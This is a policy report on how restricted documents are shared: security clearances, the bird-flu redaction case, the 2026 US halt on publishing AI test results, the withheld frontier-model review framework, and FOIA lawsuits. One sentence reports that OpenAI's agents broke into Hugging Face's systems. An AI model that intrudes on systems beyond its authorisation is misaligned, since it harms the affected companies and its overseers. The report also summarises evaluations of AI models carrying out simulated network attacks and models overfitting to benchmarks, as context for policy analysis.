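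The EU does weigh the public interest when an institution withholds documents to protect commercial interests, and its courts have applied that exception to AI. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked for documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an AI lie detector on travellers at borders. The funding agency released some and withheld others to protect the companies and institutes involved. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal because some of the withheld material was not commercially sensitive. It let the agency withhold the rest, and did not accept that democratic oversight of the technology was an overriding reason to publish it. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. There is no equally prominent AI case under Section 24.

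## How are vetted readers chosen and bound?

Under Executive Order 13526, a person may read a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the document. Anyone who restricts an unclassified document can choose other conditions, which are usually less strict.

### How someone gets a US clearance

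A person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency, or a contractor with classified work, sponsors them for a particular job. The State Department, for instance, begins its background investigation only after making a conditional job offer. Applicants must normally be US citizens, although an agency with compelling reasons can give limited access to a foreign national whose special expertise it needs.

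The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers against records and interviews. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of these investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) list 13 subjects to consider, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Adjudicators judge the whole person, so an old offence does not necessarily disqualify an applicant, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A relative abroad can count against an applicant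 if the contact creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure, which is awkward in a field as international as AI.

A successful applicant is eligible for access but can't yet open any documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). For each document, someone in the executive branch must also decide that the person needs it to carry out or assist a government function. Clearances are common, so this second test is the main limit on who can read a document. DCSA's monitoring scheme includes about 984,000 people from industry alone, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers.

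The need-to-know test also excludes independent critics, because finding mistakes in a government analysis is not a government function unless the government has asked for it. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies waive the test for historians and some former senior officials, but not for outside experts on current AI policy.

### How long it takes

From January to March 2026, the fastest 90% of cases in the tier that includes Top Secret took an average of 148 days from start to finish, about twice the 75-day target, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Contractors wait longer, with the latest averages reported by ClearanceJobs at 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. In both cases, adjudication took longer than the investigation.

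These figures are not directly comparable. The contractor averages count every case, including the slowest, while the government-wide figure includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. Older figures are also unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness figures in a sample of 2024 data were inaccurate. Much of what agencies had told Congress and the public since 2020 understated the wait.

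If an agency sponsored an outside expert for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of a 30-day model review under Executive Order 14409, and the clearance took the average time for contractors, the expert would receive it seven months after the review ended.

An agency in a hurry will therefore prefer people who already hold clearances. The Pentagon takes about two days to accept the existing clearance of someone who moves between its organisations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This favours former officials and defence contractors over university researchers, regardless of who knows more about AI.

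### What the reader gives up

People who sign the standard nondisclosure agreement promise never to give classified information to anyone unauthorised, even after their job and clearance end. Someone who breaks the agreement can lose their job and any money they made from the disclosure. People with access to the most closely held intelligence also agree to submit later writing on related subjects for government review before they show it to a publisher.

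The Supreme Court enforced such a promise strictly in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained any secrets, but the Court still let the government take his profits.

An AI researcher who reads one highly classified test report might have to ask, before publishing any later paper on the same subject, whether officials need to see it first. That burden may outweigh the value of reading the report.

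The government also keeps checking people after it clears them. DCSA (2026) announced in May that it would no longer require periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractor staff. Instead, it uses continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to possible problems. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract, and industry representatives complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts.

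British vetting also starts with a sponsor. Access to Secret material usually requires a Security Check. Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a searching interview about the applicant's private life and finances. British officials pay more attention to length of residence, usually looking for five years at the lower level and ten at the higher, although some posts are only for British nationals. A foreign AI researcher who has settled in London may therefore have a better chance of clearance than one who has settled in Washington. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to officials and government contractors even if they have signed nothing, and in some circumstances to journalists who publish a damaging leak.

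### Who is left out

Most academics never reach the investigation stage because nobody sponsors them. Journalists also lack sponsors, and few could do their work under a lifelong duty of secrecy. Howard Morland and his editor refused clearances in the hydrogen bomb case for this reason. The citizenship rule excludes most foreign researchers, including many who work at American AI companies.

Members of Congress don't need clearances to read classified material, but their aides do. In 2019 Senator Chris Murphy proposed a top-level clearance for one personal aide to each senator on the committees that oversee classified programmes, then withdrew the proposal, according to POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020). That he asked for only one aide per senator suggests such aides were scarce. Without a cleared aide who has technical training, a senator may be unable to judge whether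 a classified threshold for AI models makes sense.

### Lighter methods

Think tanks and AI companies cannot grant security clearances, so they most often use nondisclosure contracts instead. The threat of a lawsuit helps only if the organization can identify the leaker and money can repair the damage. The organization also has to trust the reader to store the document securely.

In a supervised reading room, people read a copy on the premises, usually without a phone, and leave it behind. This prevents copying, and a break-in at a reader's office exposes nothing. It can't stop people from remembering what they read, so it protects a long list of test questions better than a short fact, such as that a country's AI programme depends on one supplier. It also makes errors harder to find, because readers can't take the figures home to check them or show a page to a colleague who knows more.

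Cybersecurity teams use a still lighter method, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender puts a coloured label on a warning to show how far the recipient may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard and published it as *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The table shows how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the labels in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

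| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people taking part in the exchange |
| Amber+Strict | The recipient's organisation |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients |
| Green | The wider community |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. But the labels are not legally binding, as CISA notes, so the main penalty for ignoring one is that the sender may stop sending warnings. That matters much less to someone who has received a single strategy paper and expects no more than to a security team that relies on regular warnings.

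The labels could work well for a report on data-centre weaknesses. An operator could receive it under Amber+Strict during repairs, and the author could later relax the label to Amber so the operator could warn its customers.

None of these methods checks the reader's background, so the holder must judge for itself whom to invite, which can favour organisations it already knows. In 2021 CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to share information with industry, but never published clear membership criteria. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later urged it to be more open about how to join. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a policy memo that recounts this history and makes the same complaint about trusted partners.

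### The bird-flu papers

The closest test of publishing a redacted study and giving the details to vetted scientists came in 2011 and 2012, with research on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. The virus rarely spreads between people, but it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections by May 2012. Two US-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately found genetic changes that let it pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Health officials could use the results to look for dangerous strains, but a terrorist might also use them to make one.

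Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In October 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. The first eight reviewers received the manuscripts by courier, with orders to destroy them afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board had never recommended a restriction before 21 November, when it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.

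The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication and the authors reluctantly agreed to redact. The Department of Health and Human Services promised a secure system for readers with a legitimate need. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) listed the questions that the system's designers would have had to answer. They included who would store the restricted details, who would judge each applicant, including scientists who entered the field later, and how to stop readers from passing the details on or publishing new research that revealed them.

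Export law made this much harder. The United States exempts fundamental research from its export controls only if the researchers share it freely. By agreeing to redact, the researchers lost the exemption, and both US and Dutch controls took effect, according to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). The redaction was meant to keep the details from terrorists, but the controls also kept them from the virologists who were supposed to receive them. When the board met again in March, officials had to obtain export licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their printed copies.

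There were diplomatic obstacles too. Under a 2011 agreement, countries share flu samples through the World Health Organization (WHO) in return for a share in the benefits of the research. Some countries might have stopped sending samples if they thought the United States was keeping the results to itself. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that a WHO meeting in February 2012 recommended full publication after experts concluded that nobody could build a controlled-access system quickly. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the board that other countries' freedom-of-information laws were also a problem.

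By the board's meeting on 29 and 30 March, redaction was no longer practical. Board member Michael Imperiale told NPR that officials had ruled out any system for sharing with "only some people and not others", so the choice was to publish in full or not at all. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) also gave scientific reasons. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the data might help officials monitor wild strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term. So the vote does not show that the board had come to see redaction as a mistake. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, and several colleagues still thought controlled access would have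 been the best option, according to Scientific American, and the board again urged the government to create a system for it.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. The Dutch government kept its export controls on Fouchier's for longer, and *Science* published it in June.

The only thing the board wanted left out was any additional information that would help someone build a virus both lethal and airborne. In April a letter by Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, leaked to the press. In it he complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to favour publication, and mentioned that Fouchier had told the closed meeting about another mutation that was not in the paper. That mutation was probably part of what the board wanted left out. If so, the leak of a vetted reader's complaint about the process revealed to the public that a restricted finding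 existed.

### Which obstacles apply to AI

Export law would affect some AI analyses but not most. The US rules cover listed technologies and technical information about them, so they are unlikely to apply to a forecast or a treaty proposal. They might apply to a detailed account of how to make advanced chips, and sharing that account with a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. A university group that let the government review its technical work for security before publication could lose the research exemption, as the bird-flu researchers did.

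AI strategists don't depend on other countries for anything like virus samples, so a country left off the list of readers has less to withhold in return. They also don't need a journal to release their work. *Nature*'s editors decided after the affair not to redact key details or limit access to chosen readers in future, but a think tank can do both with its own report, as Gladstone did.

A private author has fewer means of choosing and binding readers than the US government had. Harris and Harris invited readers to write in for more information, but published no procedure for vetting them. The task is easier when the likely readers are a few data-centre operators than when they are flu scientists all over the world. It may be harder for a paper about racing China, because nobody can list everyone who should read it.

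Late restriction is also a problem in both fields. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta a month before the board saw his paper. Similarly, the more than 100 specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed knew parts of their report before anyone masked any of the text.

### Loyalty, expertise and criticism

None of the 13 subjects in the US guidelines concerns whether a person understands the documents they will read. The sponsor is supposed to ensure this by hiring competent people, but it hires them to do its work and may have little interest in finding someone to show that the work is wrong. Even a large group of cleared readers can therefore miss an error that a specialist outside the group would notice at once. Each new reader adds to the risk of a leak, so admitting every specialist would not be a solution.

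The Federation of American Scientists memo points out that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps to set the classified benchmarks and also decides which models meet them, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure facilities, should test the models against the benchmarks. These centres have the advantage of not relying on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them, including some that set the benchmarks.

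There is a little evidence that this kind of dependence affects people. The NIH ran the biosecurity board and had funded both the flu research and some of the board's members. When *Nature*'s reporter asked whether members might have feared voting against the NIH's interests, Imperiale replied, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind." He said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute paid for the research, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". Six members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, so if there was pressure, it did not silence everyone.

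A government critic with a security clearance has more to fear. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked. Krebs had not criticised a classified document, but any contractor could see that one person's public statements might lead to their colleagues losing access too.

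Even a reader who isn't afraid to criticize a restricted analysis can't fully explain the criticism in public. Someone who has read the White House's review rules under a promise of secrecy can say that the rules are sound, and the White House will probably be happy to quote that. But a reader who thinks the threshold in those rules is wrong can't say what it is or why it fails, so officials can easily dismiss the objection as vague. The public will therefore tend to hear a more favorable view of a restricted analysis than its readers hold.

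## Why did the US government stop publishing AI test results and withhold its review rules in 2026?

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August they decided not to publish the rules for reviewing new ones. They never fully explained either decision in public. Much of what outsiders know about their reasons comes from anonymous officials and the order of events.

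### What CAISI published before June 2026

In the year before the halt, CAISI published detailed reports on several Chinese models. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek described significant security weaknesses. Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited these findings in a letter defending CAISI's public work. In November, NIST released CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI also scored how closely the model's answers matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

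NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, is a good example of what readers got. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, almost level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 91%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have looked at the results and then picked the tests that made a Chinese model look weak.

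CAISI combined the tests into one figure using a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. This cost comparison could help a business choose between the two models, but it would not help anyone attack a computer.

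NIST's press release of 5 May, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Some accounts of the halt, including The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), say that CAISI had published that many, which is almost certainly a misreading. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI had never made most of its work public, and in June it stopped publishing the rest.

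### Mythos and the executive order

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model that finds and exploits software flaws, seems to be a large part of why the administration changed its mind about testing. Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met separately with trade groups and with technology and cybersecurity companies to discuss Mythos and similar models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments.

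By late May the White House had drafted an order that would give federal agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it a few hours before the planned announcement. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the testing period was cut to 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the draft and Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June.

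Two main parts of the order bear on secrecy. In the first, the White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process also sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". NIST, which CAISI is part of, has only a consultative role.

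The classified process covers only hacking ability. The order does not mention CAISI or direct anyone to stop publishing test results.

The second part is the voluntary framework, the rules that the White House later withheld. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer for the model.

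The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It says only that their early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, so organisations like these are plausible candidates. Anthropic had already done something similar in Project Glasswing, but the company chose the recipients itself. Trusted partners get access to a model but not necessarily to the review rules, so a hospital could receive a covered model without learning why officials had decided to cover it.

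Developers had reason to want to read the rules even though the review process was voluntary. Trump's order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. The government also acted outside the voluntary process. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center pointed out that the classified tests could not have begun by then.

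### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

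The Journal's sources were anonymous, and nobody gave a reason on the record. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The new order explains the timing of the halt but does not explain its breadth well, since officials could have classified the hacking results and let CAISI keep publishing mathematics scores and running costs.

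The most charitable explanation is that models like Mythos had made it more dangerous to publish facts about AI. Gizmodo, summarising the Journal, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. But the Journal presented Mythos as the reason for the administration's general change in approach, and neither outlet described a CAISI report that had helped an attacker.

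Rivalry inside the government may explain more. Some officials thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, according to the Hindustan Times text. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May it told CAISI to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

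That last instruction is hard to justify on security grounds, because a press release naming three companies wouldn't help an attacker. It looks more like a wish to control what the government said about AI testing while the order was unfinished. But officials in a turf dispute have good reason to describe the other side unkindly. The two explanations can also both be true, since someone who sincerely thinks hacking tests belong with the NSA will also want the NSA to have more influence.

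### Has publication resumed?

Publication has partly resumed. On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new Moonshot model that anyone would soon be able to download. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

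CAISI thus disclosed that a model about to become freely available could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself. If officials had stopped the earlier reports because such facts were too dangerous to publish, they had apparently changed their minds within six weeks, at least for Chinese models. In May CAISI had listed scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name, but the text of the July assessment gives only averages for the leading American models. This might reflect a policy of showing that China is behind while revealing little about American capabilities. CAISI might also have confidentiality agreements with American companies, which would not cover Moonshot.

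CAISI has also kept publishing guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for AI agents that act without instructions during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November it asked for public comments on a draft on measuring the extra help that AI gives people, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump had told the government to use in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI also renamed itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

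These documents explain how to test a model but not how the newest American models performed. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and noted that Congress had begun in August to ask why. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

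A shortage of staff and money might partly explain why CAISI has published so little since June, though it cannot explain why CAISI stopped publishing that month. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it has lost staff and gone months without a permanent director. Testing models for the government may leave it little time to write for the public.

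### A framework for invited companies

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this to Axios on Monday 3 August but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on Tuesday that they and Meta were still waiting for the final details.

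Later that day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including Nvidia, and told them it would not be made public. Semafor reported that officials planned a public event later in the month to promote the framework. Semafor asked the White House why it was keeping the text private and got no answer.

The closest thing to an official explanation was the remark to Axios that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified. The remark is legally correct, since nothing in the order requires anyone to publish the framework, but it doesn't explain why the White House wanted to withhold the document.

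Much of the content reached the press the same day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covered only closed models, which run on the developer's own systems, and stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release. They said that various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews, and that companies should submit models as close to release as possible. Many firms with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

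A briefing for competing companies provides little secrecy. Several people leaked the contents of this one within hours, and any foreign government could read what they said. If officials wanted to keep the framework's broad outline from a rival, the restriction had already failed. It still hurt smaller American developers, who needed the exact wording to decide whether to take part and had to rely on other companies' recollections.

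Those recollections were not always clear. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their unreleased model while the government examined it. That would be a significant new burden, since AI companies use their best models internally. But "employees" could just as well mean government employees, in which case the limit is an ordinary security precaution. Anyone able to read the text could presumably tell which was meant.

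### The case for secrecy

Officials have said very little to defend their decisions, so most of the case for them has to be inferred. Two parts of it are in the order itself, which classifies the threshold and promises confidentiality to companies that hand over their models.

DeepSeek's results somewhat support the worry that developers would build models to fall just below a known threshold, because V4 Pro looked much better on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. This doesn't prove cheating, since any company will advertise its best scores. Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the renamed CAISI, made a related argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It said that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on the test without gaining the ability it is supposed to measure.

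PortBench shows that a tester can guard against this by keeping the questions secret while still publishing the scores. But a secret threshold, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

The argument that test results could help attackers is most convincing for unreleased American models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the results show roughly what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If a foreign intelligence service learned which company's next model could break into a well-defended network, it would know which company to steal from. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the review itself, noting that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become targets.

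The argument is much less convincing for a model that anyone can download. Criminals can test it themselves, while a hospital's security staff may depend on CAISI to warn them.

The best argument for secrecy is probably that companies share more in confidence, and the government needs their goodwill because they can refuse review. The order therefore lets officials see covered models only under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. CAISI's agreements had depended on similar trust.

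But the government can protect companies' secrets without withholding its own rules. There is also some evidence that CAISI's publications had not put companies off. In early June OpenAI publicly asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, according to the Hindustan Times text. Admittedly, OpenAI had little to fear from reports showing that its Chinese competitors were months behind.

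### The political reaction

Budd, a Republican who supported most of the administration's policy, raised one of the first objections. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government should secure critical infrastructure, but asked them to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

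Budd's main concern was competition with China. He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies improve their own tests, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. On this view, publication itself serves national security, so officials who stop it for security reasons need to weigh that loss. His qualification still let them withhold anything dangerous. The Kimi K3 assessment came four weeks later and was the kind of report he wanted, although there is no evidence that his letter prompted it.

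Smaller developers had more practical complaints about the framework. People in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan reported that some companies with open models did not know whether they could submit them, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

The first complaint is hard to answer, because a voluntary scheme cannot attract companies that are not allowed to read its terms. The case for the second is more mixed. If the leaks were accurate, open models are exempt, and their developers might be glad to avoid a delay of up to 30 days before release. But they would need to know for certain that they were exempt, and be able to show their customers that the exemption was not a judgement on their products.

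Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger, enforceable rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, who was co-sponsoring a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control, argued that this oversight belonged in an agency that people could see and question.

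In September more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right, and the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen. They wrote that secrecy would lose the government public trust and could entrench the largest AI companies, and that Congress should be told what was in the framework.

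These groups would probably disagree about what the rules should be. R Street suspects they are too strict, while Public Citizen has more reason to fear they are too weak. Both need to see the text to find out. The letter also came at a bad time for the White House, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer, and Protect Democracy had just sued to obtain the framework.

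CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework's text. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised to adopt safety policies with internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord did not set out how the government would check the companies. Those rules were in the seven pages that the government refused to give Protect Democracy a month later.

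## Can freedom-of-information law open restricted AI documents?

Freedom-of-information law can open some restricted AI documents, but it works better against a public body that claims the law doesn't apply to it than against one that accepts the law and says a particular document is secret. Two American lawsuits illustrate the difference. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington, sued a federal AI commission that met in private, and won access to its records and its later meetings. In 2026 Protect Democracy sued for the White House's rules for reviewing frontier models. Two months later it received a list of 30 documents, but the government refused to release any of them.

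### The commission that met in private

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise it and the president on developing AI for national defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In its first year the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, according to EPIC, but it didn't let the public into any of the meetings.

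EPIC requested the commission's records and asked to attend its meetings. It sued on 27 September 2019, after the commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more. In October Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order immediate release, because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

The government's main defence was that the commission was not an "agency", so FOIA did not apply. McFadden rejected this on 3 December. FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words when it set up the commission. Congress had also exempted a different body from FOIA in the same statute, but not the commission. McFadden therefore did not need to consider how sensitive the commission's work was.

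The commission then argued that if it was an agency under FOIA, it could not also be an advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers groups that advise the federal government. They must announce their meetings in advance, let the public attend and make their papers available, although they can close a session to discuss classified matters. McFadden ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (1 June 2020) that the commission had to obey both laws. He saw no conflict between them, because FOIA concerns existing documents that someone has requested, while FACA mainly concerns what a body must do as it works.

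McFadden also found that federal law defines "agency" in two ways. Under the older definition, a body must have "substantial independent authority", which usually means the power to investigate or to make final and binding decisions. The commission could only make recommendations, so it did not meet the older definition, although it was an agency under FOIA's broader one. EPIC lost some of its other claims because of this, but the finding is consistent with treating the commission as an advisory body.

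The commission released its first records, 105 pages, in January 2020 and had released 14 batches by the end of February 2021. One batch contained an internal report on Chinese surveillance that described the consequences as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI. Others contained papers from the private working groups, members' emails and a presentation that endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants. The releases let the public see some of what the commission had read before making its recommendations.

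Some material stayed closed. For example, the commission released an email exchange about a footnote criticising the European Union's data protection law but masked the correspondents' names. The June order also came too late for the public to attend the first year's meetings, so people had to reconstruct them from papers.

After the order, the commission held public meetings and approved its final report at one of them on 1 March 2021. EPIC had submitted comments urging the commission to propose binding limits on the use of AI. The report recommended safeguards such as impact assessments and an independent auditor, but EPIC complained that the report proposed no substantive limits. Being able to watch the commission and comment on its work gave EPIC little influence over the report.

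The commission and its meetings ended in October 2021, when its legal mandate expired. EPIC was lucky that it lasted that long, because Congress had originally set it to end in October 2020, only four months after the ruling on meetings, and extended it by a year while the lawsuit was under way.

### Bodies outside the law's reach

The commission was outside the White House. For offices inside it, courts still ask whether the office has substantial independent authority or only advises the president. An earlier court held that the White House science office was an agency because it evaluated federal programmes independently. The Council of Economic Advisers is not an agency, because it only appraises programmes and makes recommendations. A 1996 ruling also placed the National Security Council, where much of the government's most sensitive strategy work takes place, outside FOIA.

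Whether the public can request a restricted analysis may depend on which office has a copy. Harris and Harris said the full text of their report circulated inside the White House. If the science office kept a copy, anyone could request it, although the office might refuse because the report contained confidential commercial information. FOIA would not apply if only the president's closest advisers kept copies.

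FACA also has gaps. It probably does not cover the White House's August 2026 briefing on the review rules, because the invited companies came to hear about a finished document, not to advise the government as a group. It is more likely to cover Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), three watchdog groups sued under FACA on 2 November, about a month after the panel began work.

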